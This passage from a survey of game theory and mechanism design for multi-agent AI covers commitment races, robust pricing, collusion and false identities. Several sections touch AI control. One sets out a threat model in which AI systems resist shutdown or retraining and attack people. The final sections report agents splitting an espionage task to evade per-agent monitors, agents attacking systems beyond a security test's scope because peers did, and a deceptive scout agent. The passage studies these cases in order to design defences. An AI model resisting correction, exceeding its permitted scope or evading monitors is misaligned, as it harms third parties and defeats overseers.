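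Agents may also race to commit first. In the server example, suppose each agent can irrevocably commit to going ahead. If one agent commits and the other finds out before committing itself, the second agent waits and the first earns 2. Each agent therefore wants to commit as early as possible. If both commit before hearing about the other's commitment, both go ahead and each loses 10.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that such early commitments can be disastrous. An agent that considers only the consequences of its options, and not whether someone's bad behaviour created them, gives way once its rival has committed, so its rival benefits from committing first. Committing first would bring no such benefit against an agent known never to give way, but two such agents would still crash the server. Small, visible steps, like the capped pledges above, are safer because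 neither agent can bind itself completely before the other can respond.

### Contracts between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that contracts could prevent a violent conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. They consider AI systems that are too strong for people to control reliably, but not strong enough to defeat people without serious losses or risk. Under current law, such a system would be property. Its owner could shut it down or retrain it, and a system that expected this would have a reason to resist. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The first number in each cell is people's payoff.

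| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AI systems deciding whether to attack each other face another prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Threatening AI systems with legal penalties would do little to deter them, since they already expect people to shut them down. A contract not to attack would not work either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

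A right not to be deleted would help only under some payoffs. Suppose people exploit AI systems without destroying them. The AI systems will submit only if they keep more than 1,000, and people will prefer this to leaving the systems alone only if people keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. People would also gain by withdrawing the right later, so AI systems would have little reason to trust it.

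Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system could then, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing power. Without a contract, each such trade is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat, while a side that cheats alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. With a contract, a side that cheats has to pay damages and legal costs, which leaves each side with 2, so both do best to keep the deal. At 3 per trade, each side has earned more after 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

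This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades are necessary, but it can also make any number of trades insufficient. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if

**δ > 0.9994.**

If δ is the chance that trade continues, each side must believe the chance of trade ending is below 0.06% per trade. That limit works out to about 6% a year with 100 trades a year, and about 45% with 1,000. Peace is therefore more secure when trade is more frequent or each deal is more valuable.

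Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even if trade is worth more than an attack. If endless trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better to trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack at the start. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would signal people's intention to cooperate, and cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between human groups. But AI systems may differ from people in relevant ways, such as being able to copy themselves.

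AI systems would also have to trust human courts to rule against people, and human governments not to revoke their rights or tax away what they earn. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would lose their own gains from trade if they broke that trust. This is convincing only while AI systems need people's consent to trade and people gain more from trading than from taking control.

The balance of power may also change. AI systems that surpass people at every task might still trade with them, because an AI system gains by paying people to maintain its servers when its own time is worth more elsewhere. AI systems would lose this reason to trade if people had nothing useful left to offer, or if keeping people alive used energy that AI systems valued more than human work. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI system that could defeat people with almost no loss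 to itself.

Contracts and property could help an AI system become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because conflict is nearly certain without them. Their argument assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If peace would have lasted without these rights, granting them could give AI systems more power without preventing a conflict.

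To limit this risk, Salib and Goldstein would prohibit AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. They would also require the systems to record how they use computing power. Owning property would give AI systems something to lose if they broke these rules, but a fine deters only a system that expects people to be able to collect it.

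## How much efficiency does a design give up to work under uncertainty?

Designers have to set fines, tolls and payments in advance, usually from an estimate of how agents will behave. If they fit the rules too closely to that estimate, a small error in it can make the rules fail. They can leave room for error, but this makes the design less efficient even when the estimate is right.

### Paying for a margin of error

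*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents label pictures as cats or tigers. Half the pictures show cats and half show tigers, and studying a picture costs an agent 0.1. Nobody can check the labels, so the designer pays each agent r when their labels agree and charges each r when they differ.

If both agents are right 90% of the time, honest labels agree 82% of the time, and an agent earns (0.82 − 0.18)r = 0.64r on average. With r = 5/32, this is 0.1, so the designer pays no more than the work costs. But if the agents are actually right only 80% of the time, their labels agree 68% of the time and each earns about 0.056 on average. This is less than the cost of studying the pictures, so they stop studying them.

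A larger r prevents this, but costs more if the original estimate was right.

| Lowest accuracy at which agents still do the work | r | Designer's cost per label if accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.156 | 0.100 |
| **85%** | 0.204 | 0.131 |
| **80%** | 0.278 | 0.178 |
| **70%** | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| **About 66%** | 1 | 0.640 |

If the rate of agreement could be as much as η below 82%, the extra cost per label is

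0.1 · 2η / (0.64 − 2η).

Each of the first few percentage points adds about 3% to the cost, and later ones add more. Han and colleagues prove a general bound of the same form, in which the extra cost is roughly proportional to the error the designer wants to tolerate, as long as that error is small. (Honesty is a best response here only if the other agent is honest. Two agents that always answered "cat" would agree every time without looking.)

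The extra payments are transfers, so they do not reduce welfare. Many robustness results also concern the designer's revenue or spending rather than welfare.

A design can allow for errors in its estimates while giving up little efficiency. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) considers a designer that allocates a good and can pay to check agents' claims. In its experiments, a mechanism tuned to one estimated distribution had a worst-case payoff of 0, compared with 0.2 for several robust mechanisms. One of these did almost as well as the tuned mechanism even when the estimate was correct. However, it was designed for agents whose types are independent, and another robust mechanism did better when types were often strongly correlated.

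### Three standards for one price

A designer that knows very little has to choose what kind of guarantee it wants. Hartline compares three kinds, using the example of a seller with one item and one buyer. The seller knows only that the buyer's value, v, is between 1 and 100. If it knew v, it would charge v.

- The *guaranteed revenue* of a pricing rule is the least it can earn.
- Its *guaranteed ratio* is the smallest share it can earn of what an informed seller would earn.
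- Its *worst-case regret* is the most by which it can fall short of an informed seller. (This is not the regret of a learning agent, defined earlier.)

A price of 1 maximises guaranteed revenue, because every buyer accepts it.

To maximise the guaranteed ratio, the seller has to randomise. It charges 1 with probability ρ = 1/(1 + ln 100) ≈ 0.178, and otherwise draws a price p between 1 and 100 with density ρ/p. A buyer accepts any price up to v, so the seller's expected revenue is

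ρ + ∫₁ᵛ p · (ρ/p) dp = ρ + ρ(v − 1) = ρv.

This is 17.8% of v for every buyer.

To minimise worst-case regret, the seller draws a price p at random between 100/e ≈ 36.8 and 100, with density 1/p. On average it earns v − 36.8 from a buyer whose value v is above 36.8 and nothing from any other buyer, so its expected regret is never more than 36.8.

| Rule | Guaranteed revenue | Guaranteed ratio | Worst-case regret |
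|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of 1** | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| **Ratio rule** | 0.18 | 17.8% | 82.2 |
| **Regret rule** | 0 | 0% | 36.8 |

Each rule does poorly by the other standards because it protects the seller against a different buyer. The price of 1 protects the seller when the buyer's value is low, and the regret rule does so when it is high. If the buyer's value is 10, the price of 1 earns 1, the regret rule earns 0 and the other rule earns 1.8. If the value is 100, they earn 1, 63.2 and 17.8 respectively.

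No pricing rule can guarantee a ratio above 17.8%, because if v is 100 with probability ρ and has density ρ/v below 100, every price earns an expected share of 17.8% of v. A seller can guarantee more only by learning more about the buyer. If it knew that v was between 1 and 10, it could guarantee 30%.

Hartline prefers ratios when the designer doesn't know the scale of the values. No rule can guarantee any revenue if values can be arbitrarily small, or limit regret if they can be arbitrarily large. But a seller that needs a minimum income to survive has good reason to choose the safe price.

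The choice of standard matters less when the designer knows more. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) finds that if the seller knows the average value, the best rule for ratios can reach up to 68% of the best attainable result on each of the three standards. The best rule for revenue can reach up to 58%, and the best rule for regret up to 44%.

Competition can also make up for not knowing the distribution of bidders' values. Suppose n bidders draw their values independently from the same unknown distribution, which satisfies a common technical condition called regularity. A second-price auction then earns at least 1 − 1/n of the revenue of an auction designed for that distribution, or at least 90% with ten bidders.

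A guarantee may also depend too heavily on the assumed range. If the buyer's value turns out to be 0.99, the safe price of 1 earns nothing. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that many mechanisms with the best worst-case guarantee have this weakness, and propose widening the set of assumed cases to include all nearby ones. A price of 0.95 would give up 5% of the guaranteed revenue but allow for a small error in the assumed range.

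### Trade without knowing the values

When a buyer and a seller each have a private price limit, no unsubsidised mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the designer knows how values are distributed, the best such mechanism always achieves at least half of the possible gains from trade, and for some distributions hardly more. Earlier results had only placed the worst case between 31.7% and 73.6%. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of more complex markets.

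A designer that doesn't know the distribution can toss a coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Hartline proves that this *random-proposer mechanism* achieves at least half of what the best tailored mechanism would. The side making the offer does at least as well as it would under the tailored mechanism, and each side makes the offer half the time, so together they get at least half of the tailored mechanism's total.

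The result is often much better. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the random-proposer mechanism achieves 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the best mechanism designed for that distribution.

Tossing a coin to decide who proposes does worse when one side has little incentive to make an offer the other is likely to accept. Suppose the buyer's value is known to be 100, and the seller would accept an offer of b with probability 1/(100 − b), which reaches 1 at b = 99. Every offer up to 99 then earns the buyer 1 on average, so it may as well offer 0, which the seller accepts 1% of the time. If the seller proposes instead, it asks for 100 and every trade happens. The average gains from trade are 1 when the buyer proposes and 5.6 when the seller does, so the coin toss achieves 59% of the maximum. A designer that knew the distribution would always let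 the seller propose.

The random-proposer mechanism can achieve less than half of the gains that would be possible if both sides' values were known. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) gives distributions for which it achieves less than 49.5%. According to Liu and colleagues, its worst case lies between 37% and 44%. A designer that knows the distribution can guarantee 50%, while one that uses the random-proposer mechanism can guarantee at least 37%.

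However, this assumes that the proposer knows how the other side's values are distributed, even though the designer does not, and can use that knowledge to make the best offer. An AI agent that has just entered a market may be unable to do this.

### When asking for the truth guarantees nothing

The revelation principle doesn't help a designer that doesn't know the distribution, because the designer cannot build the agents' strategies into the rules when those strategies depend on the distribution. Hartline proves that without a subsidy, no truthful mechanism that ignores the distribution can guarantee any fixed share of the gains from trade.

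To see why, suppose such a mechanism makes every worthwhile trade happen at least half the time, and exactly half the time when the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100. If the buyer claimed a limit just above $60, it would still trade at least half the time and would pay no more than about $60, so it would gain at least $20 on average. Honesty must therefore give the buyer at least $20, and by the same argument it must give the seller at least $20. But a trade worth $40 that happens half the time creates only $20 on average, which is less than the $40 they need together. The same contradiction arises for any fixed share above zero.

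A designer who insists on truthful mechanisms can lose some of the robust guarantee that other mechanisms would provide. Hartline calls the share lost the *revelation gap*. In two-sided trade, the designer loses the whole guarantee. The gap is smaller when a seller wants to maximise revenue and knows only one earlier buyer's value, s. Under a common assumption about the distribution of values, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 64.8% of the best possible revenue. The seller can guarantee 77.2% by making the buyer decide whether to pay 0.824 · s before the buyer learns s. The buyer knows the average of s, so its decision reflects information that the seller lacks.

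In theory, a designer could ask the agents to report the distribution and check their answers against one another. Hartline regards this as a flaw in the model rather than a practical solution.

### Predictions that may be wrong

A designer can also use a prediction, perhaps from a machine-learning model, without trusting it completely. The *consistency* of such a mechanism is the performance it guarantees when the prediction is right. Its *robustness*, in this literature, is the performance it guarantees no matter how wrong the prediction is.

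*Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies a designer that assigns jobs to n machines. Each machine belongs to an agent, and only that agent knows how long the machine would take to do each job. The designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible, and measures performance as the ratio of that finishing time to the best possible one.

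Without predictions, no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n. If the designer uses the best schedule for the predicted times, the ratio is 1 when the prediction is right but can be arbitrarily large when it is wrong.

Chan and colleagues use the prediction to weight the agents' reports. Suppose a job is predicted to take one hour on machine A and two on machine B, but the best schedule gives it to B because A has other work. The mechanism doubles A's reported time, compares it with B's, and gives the job to the machine with the lower number, or to B if they tie. B gets the job if the prediction is right, but A gets it if the job would really take five hours on B. The winner's payment is based on the longest time it could have reported and still won, so lying does not help.

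Their mechanism EdgeSkip has a consistency of 4 and a robustness of 2n − 2, compared with 6 and 2n for an earlier one. With unlimited time to compute the schedule, a mechanism of this weighted kind can combine any consistency C above 1 with a robustness of

**max{n, (n − 1) · C/(C − 1)},**

and none can do better. For deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms in general, Chan and colleagues prove only a weaker limit, max{n, C/(C − 1)}. With ten machines, the numbers are as follows.

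| Consistency | Robustness of the best weighted mechanism | Proven limit for any deterministic strategy-proof mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| **1.1** | 99 | 11 |
| **1.5** | 27 | 10 |
| **2** | 18 | 10 |
| **4** | 12 | 10 |
| **10** | 10 | 10 |

Moderate reliance on the prediction raises the worst-case ratio only slightly. Improving consistency from 10 to 4 raises it from 10 to 12, but improving consistency further to 1.1 raises it to 99.

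A perfectly consistent mechanism has no protection against a wrong prediction, because a strategy-proof mechanism cannot always correct the mistake after seeing the agents' reports. Suppose job *a* can run only on machine 1, job *c* only on machine 2, and job *b* on either.

| | Predicted hours | True hours |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* on machine 1** | 9 | Almost 0 |
| ***b* on machine 1** | 1 | Just over 1 |
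| ***b* on machine 2** | 9 | Just under 9 |
| ***c* on machine 2** | Almost 0 | 1 |

If the prediction is right, the best schedule puts *b* on machine 2 and finishes after nine hours, so a perfectly consistent mechanism has to choose it. With the true times, putting *b* on machine 1 could finish everything in about an hour. But compared with the prediction, machine 1 reports a shorter time for the job it already has and a longer time for *b*. If that report could win it *b*, its agent would have a reason to lie in one of the two cases, so a truthful mechanism can't give it *b*. Machine 2 reports a shorter time for *b* and still has to do *c*, so it keeps both jobs and takes almost ten hours. Replacing 9 with a larger number can make the ratio of the mechanism's finishing time to the best possible one arbitrarily large.

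Similar limits apply when agents choose their own servers or routes. Some mechanisms adjust delays using a prediction of which agents will take part. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) proves that if such a mechanism is perfectly consistent, it cannot limit the price of anarchy when the prediction is wrong.

### Predictions that are almost right

Real predictions are rarely exactly right, and a mechanism's consistency guarantee may fail when the prediction is slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) illustrates this with a problem that involves no other agents. A searcher on an endless line looks for a target without knowing its distance or direction. Without a prediction, the best deterministic method guarantees that the searcher walks at most nine times the distance to the target. With a prediction, the searcher can lower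 this limit to three times the distance if the prediction is right and keep it at nine if the prediction is wrong. But if the target lies one step beyond the predicted spot, the searcher can turn back just before reaching the target and end up walking almost nine times the distance.

The searcher can avoid this sudden jump by walking a random distance past the predicted spot. When the prediction is exact, the searcher can still keep the average walk to at most 3.2 times the distance to the target.

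Chan and colleagues make a similar adjustment to EdgeSkip by giving more weight to the predicted schedule. With ten machines and a tolerance of 1.2, the ratio is at most 5.8 if every job's time is within a factor of 1.2 of its prediction. In return, the worst-case guarantee weakens from 18 to about 25.

### Learning to need less insurance

A designer that works with the same agents for a long time can gradually reduce its margin of error. In the method Han and colleagues propose, the designer first checks agents' labels against an expert's until it can roughly estimate how often they agree. It then works in periods of increasing length. Before each one, it updates the estimate from all the reports so far and cuts the payments to match the remaining uncertainty.

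With N agents and T tasks, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to N√T. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore roughly doubles the total but halves the overpayment per task. Han and colleagues also prove that no method that reliably keeps agents honest can do substantially better in the worst case.

In a simulation, three agents with accuracies of 68% to 72% labelled a million items. Honesty was comfortably the best strategy in all 1,000 runs. But the designer needed an expert for roughly the first 100,000 items, at 3 per item. This cost about 300,000, a third of the cost of the agents' own work on all million items. The margins came from the proof and were not tuned for practice, so a cheaper start may be possible.

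The method also assumes that agents care only about their current payment. A patient agent might lie early to influence the estimates that determine its later payments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the same concern about auctions designed by machine learning. It adds that the revenue and incentives of such auctions can worsen sharply when the bidder population changes.

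### Which trade-offs are unavoidable?

Some trade-offs exist even when nobody behaves strategically, because the designer lacks information, and no mechanism can remove them. Suppose one job can run on either of two machines. Machine 1 is predicted to take 1 hour but could take 1,000, and machine 2 always takes 10. To keep the expected time within five hours when the prediction is right, a designer must choose machine 1 with probability at least 5/9. In the worst case, the expected time is then about 560 hours, 56 times as long as on machine 2. *A Consistency-Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of example to prove that no fixed pair of guarantees, one for when the prediction is right and one for the worst case, can hold for all such problems.

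Other proofs cover only some kinds of mechanism, so a designer may be able to avoid the trade-off by using another kind. In the scheduling problem, it is still unknown whether a mechanism without fixed weights could reduce the worst-case ratio from 99 to something closer to 11.

Suppose a seller uses an AI system to estimate a buyer's value, and the estimate is either exactly right or a hallucination unrelated to this buyer. The seller can't tell which. The seller could toss a coin to choose between charging the estimate and charging the price that would be best without it. On average, this guarantees at least half of the buyer's value if the estimate is right, and at least half of the revenue from the best price without the estimate if it is wrong. Changing the odds raises one of these guaranteed shares but lowers the other by the same amount.

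For auctions with a public prediction, *Auctions with Price Predictions* (2026) proves that this kind of mixing is the best that a broad class of truthful mechanisms can do. But Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*, show that a seller can guarantee about 82% in both cases if the estimate is kept private and the buyer knows whether the estimate is reliable.

For some distributions of buyers' values, there is no trade-off. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the buyer must decide whether to buy before learning the price, which will be the AI system's estimate of the buyer's value. If the estimate is right, the buyer knows it will pay its own value, and a tiny discount is enough to make it accept. If the estimate is a hallucination, the buyer expects to pay 50 on average, so it accepts if its value is at least 50. The seller then earns as much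 as it would from a fixed price of 50, the best price without an estimate. However, some buyers will pay more than the item is worth to them, and real customers may refuse to buy on those terms.

A prediction of who values an item most can also remove a limit on what a planner can guarantee. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) considers a planner that gives an item to one of n people, who can prove how much they want it only through wasted effort, such as queuing. Even if the planner knows the highest value exactly, the share of that value it can guarantee shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a prediction of who holds the highest value, it can guarantee a fixed share of that value when the prediction is right, and a fixed share of what the best lottery achieves when it is wrong. But a fixed share can be tiny, and the proven guarantee for the version of the mechanism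 without predictions is about 0.06% of the best lottery's result.

In some auctions, a better design could add little to the guaranteed revenue. When two bidders' values come from an unknown regular distribution, the second-price auction guarantees half of the best revenue possible if the distribution were known. Researchers have since raised this to 52.5% and proved that no auction can guarantee more than 55.6%, so most of the possible loss comes from not knowing the distribution. If the designer can also rule out distributions with a high chance of very large values, the second-price auction guarantees 71.5%, and no other auction can guarantee more.

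## What does it cost to withstand faulty, malicious or colluding agents?

A design that allows for uncertainty about honest participants can still fail if some participants crash, attack or work together. Nash equilibrium gives little protection against this, because it only ensures that no agent can gain by changing its action while all the others act as expected.

One of two games in Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) shows that a Nash equilibrium can be vulnerable to collusion. Every agent picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each earns 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two earn 2 and the rest earn nothing. Otherwise, nobody earns anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two agents can double their payoffs by switching together.

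In the other game, agents bargain around a table. If all stay, each earns 2. If any leave, those who leave earn 1 and those who stay earn nothing. No group gains by leaving, but a single departure leaves everyone who stays with nothing. If each of 70 agents has a 1% chance of crashing and dropping out, the chance that the other 69 all stay is slightly less than half. An agent that stays then earns just under 1 on average, so it does better to leave.

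### Tolerating colluders and faults

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines equilibria that withstand both colluding agents and faulty or malicious ones. Let σ assign each agent a strategy, and let uᵢ be agent i's expected payoff.

- The plan is *k-resilient* if no coalition C of up to k agents can raise any member's payoff by switching to other strategies τ: uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ₋C) for every i in C.
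- The plan is *t-immune* if agents that follow it lose nothing when a set T of up to t agents does anything at all: uᵢ(τ_T, σ₋T) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every i outside T.

A *(k, t)-robust* equilibrium is both k-resilient and t-immune, and a coalition of k agents cannot gain even while t others misbehave. A Nash equilibrium is only (1, 0)-robust. Staying at the bargaining table is k-resilient for every k, but not even 1-immune.

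The definition of resilience is strict, since a coalition succeeds if even one member gains. Abraham and colleagues chose this definition because one member may control the others, for instance by hijacking their computers, or may pay them to join.

Many games have no such equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that both defect can gain by switching to cooperation together, and in any other outcome at least one agent can gain by defecting alone. A trusted mediator can help in some games. For example, if a coordinator sends an order to a group of agents and all working agents must act on the same order, a mediator can pass the order on to everyone. Without a mediator, a faulty agent may tell different agents different things.

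Halpern summarises how many agents it takes to replace a trusted mediator with messages among the agents themselves.

| What the design relies on | Agents needed | With two colluders and one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages only** | More than 3k + 3t | 10 |
| **Known payoffs and a way to punish everyone** | More than 2k + 3t | 8 |
| **A channel on which all agents hear the same message** | More than 2k + 2t | 7 |
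| **Cryptography** | More than k + 3t | 6 |
| **Cryptography and a trusted system for checking keys** | More than k + t | 4 |

In the last three rows, an agent might still gain a tiny amount by deviating. To make a system robust, a designer must therefore add participants or infrastructure, or accept a slightly weaker guarantee.

Robustness can also take time. Suppose n agents each hold a share of a password, and any m shares together reveal it. An agent that wants to be the only one to learn the password has a reason to collect the others' shares and withhold its own. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by having the agents exchange shares in rounds. In each round, the shares are real with probability α and dummies otherwise, and nobody can tell which until everyone has shared. If anyone withholds a share, the exchange ends.

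Suppose the password is worth 1 to each agent if all learn it, 10 to an agent that learns it alone, and nothing to an agent that does not learn it. Withholding then earns 10α on average, so α can be at most 0.1, and the exchange takes ten rounds on average.

Choosing m also means trading resistance to collusion against tolerance of faults. With ten agents and m = 10, nine colluders cannot recover the password by themselves, but one crashed agent locks everyone out. With m = 7, the group can survive three crashes, but seven colluders can recover the password without the others.

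### Making collusion less profitable

When no plan can resist every coalition, a designer can look for the one that gives coalitions the least to gain. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) minimise the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs are five times those in the paper, the best plan by this standard is for a mediator to toss a coin to decide which agent cooperates and which defects.

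| Plan | Welfare | Most an agent can gain alone | Most a pair can gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both defect** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Coin toss** | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Both cooperate** | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Tolerating a possible gain of 0.5 for a lone deviator thus raises welfare from 2 to 5. Getting the last unit of welfare means tolerating a gain of 2. These figures assume that agents decide whether to follow the plan before they hear the result of the toss. An agent that has learned it must cooperate would gain 1 by defecting, so the mediator may need agents to commit in advance.

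Such plans are also hard to compute for large groups, unless the interactions between agents have a simple structure. Ordinary learning algorithms are not a substitute for computing these plans. When agents used standard low-regret algorithms in random games, Liu and colleagues found that pairs could gain more from deviating as the number of agents grew.

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies binding contracts that reduce an agent's own payoff if it does not fully cooperate. By signing them before a prisoner's dilemma, any number of agents can make joint cooperation resistant to every coalition.

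### One bidder under two names

Guarantees based on the number of colluders fail if one principal can pose as several agents. Suppose a design needs more than three times as many agents as colluders. If there are ten honest agents, an attacker can void the guarantee with five accounts, because the total of 15 agents is not more than 3 × 5.

False names can also defeat the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays an amount equal to the loss it causes the other bidders. Suppose two items are for sale. X wants both or nothing and values the pair at 10. Y values each item at 4. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 8.

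Y can instead enter as two bidders, Y1 and Y2, who each offer 10 for a different item. Their bids total 20, so they win.

- Without Y1, the others' best total would be 10, either from X taking the pair or from Y2 taking one item.
- With Y1, the others' actual total is 10, all of it from Y2.
- Y1 therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and by the same calculation so does Y2.

Y gets items worth 8 for nothing, and welfare falls from 10 to 8. If Y valued each item at only 0.1, the same bids would win and welfare would fall to 0.2. The trick carries some risk. If another bidder offered 9 for either item, each of Y's names would have to pay 9, and Y would spend 18 on items worth 8.

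A rule is *false-name-proof* if bidding honestly under one name is a dominant strategy. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proves that no such rule is always efficient when bidders can want bundles of items. The VCG mechanism is false-name-proof if items are substitutes for every bidder, so that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. X breaks this condition because it has no use for one item without the other.

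One false-name-proof rule is to sell everything as a single lot in a second-price auction. In the example, X wins and welfare is 10. But in the earlier auction of two blocks of computing time, selling both as one lot would give them to A instead of B and C, reducing welfare from 15 to 12.

The worst case for m items is much worse. If m bidders each want a different item and value it almost as much as another bidder values the full set, selling all the items as a single lot achieves only about 1/m of the best possible welfare. In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) show that, under mild conditions, no deterministic false-name-proof rule can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare. With ten items, that limit is 18%, compared with 10% for a single lot.

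A designer may therefore do better to keep the VCG mechanism and accept some false names. If the value of a bundle exceeds the combined value of its parts by only a limited amount, false names cannot push the mechanism's efficiency below a fixed share of the optimum.

### What an identity costs

AI agents make it very easy to create false identities. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.6 million registered agents in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. One of the researchers had used his own AI agent to register a million of the accounts, and he told Fortune (2026) in another article that he could register a million agents in minutes. Excluding his accounts, there were still about 35 agents per owner.

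*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by John Douceur that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, no system can completely prevent one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. In a market without such an authority, traders can distrust newcomers, but then honest newcomers lose good trades.

A platform can also charge for identities. In the auction above, a charge of more than 4 per name would make Y's trick unprofitable, because Y needs two names to gain 8. The same charge would keep out any honest bidder that expected to gain less than 4. Large markets may need lower charges. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) uses a bound on how much each identity can gain by misreporting. With n identities, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√n. The charges must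 also cover what a principal gains by shifting the market as a whole, which depends on the share of identities it controls.

An attacker may pay less per identity than the designer expects. Suppose a platform requires a phone number that costs K, each number can verify m accounts, and each account has a further cost of c. An attacker with many accounts pays

K/m + c

per account, while an honest user with one account pays K + c. With K = 1, m = 5 and c = 0.1, the attacker pays 0.30 and the honest user pays 1.10. Doubling the price of a number raises these costs to 0.50 and 2.10, so most of the burden falls on honest users. Limiting each number to one account instead raises the attacker's cost to 1.10 and leaves the honest user's cost unchanged. A principal with several legitimate agents would then need a number for each of them, though.

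Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in general in *Identity Amortization*. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimates based on one phone number per account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Redundancy can protect a system against honest errors. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them errs with probability

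3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Three copies of one model may still err 10% of the time, since copies often make the same choices. The table also shows an intermediate case, where all the judges give the same answer half the time and err independently otherwise. In the last column, one judge always votes for the wrong answer and the others err independently.

| Judges | Independent | Same answer half the time | One malicious |
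|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| **3** | 2.8% | 6.4% | 19% |
| **5** | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| **7** | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Using three judges instead of one triples the cost. Three independent judges prevent 72 errors per 1,000 decisions, but three partly similar judges prevent only 36, and adding more of them can never bring the error rate below 5%. A panel with one malicious judge needs seven members to do better than three honest, independent judges.

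Letting copies communicate does not necessarily make them more independent. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that monitors come from different model families than the agents they watch. This may require a weaker monitor, but the loss can be worthwhile. A majority vote of three independent judges that each err 15% of the time is wrong 6.1% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote of the partly similar judges that each err 10% of the time.

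### Teams with an unreliable member

When one member of a team lies, the others can find out only if their information overlaps. In the experiment with the lying scout, Anthropic compared the models with a simple strategy that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. This strategy needs three reports on the same fact, which limits how much a team can cover. Four scouts who can each check three roads can cover twelve roads once or four roads three times.

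Requiring agreement also leads to mistakes when only one agent knows something important, as in the earlier experiment where each agent in a group knew different facts. Giving all the facts to one agent avoids most of these mistakes, but then nothing protects the decision if that agent is faulty.

Agents can check one another's work without using much more computation. Anthropic had 45 agents look for software vulnerabilities, review one another's findings and submit them to a separate arbiter. In the code that independent agents also searched, the team used about as much computation per vulnerability as the independent agents did. But none of the agents in the team was deliberately deceptive, so the result doesn't show how well this structure would withstand an attack.

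Monitoring each agent separately can miss harm that agents cause as a team. Anderson describes a 2025 case in which a hacking group split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. A monitor would have needed to consider the tasks together to recognise the attack.

Misbehaviour can also spread between agents. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked another company's systems, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. Anderson notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. A study of how bad ideas spread among agents found that the risk is easy to reduce for now.

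### How open should an agent economy be?

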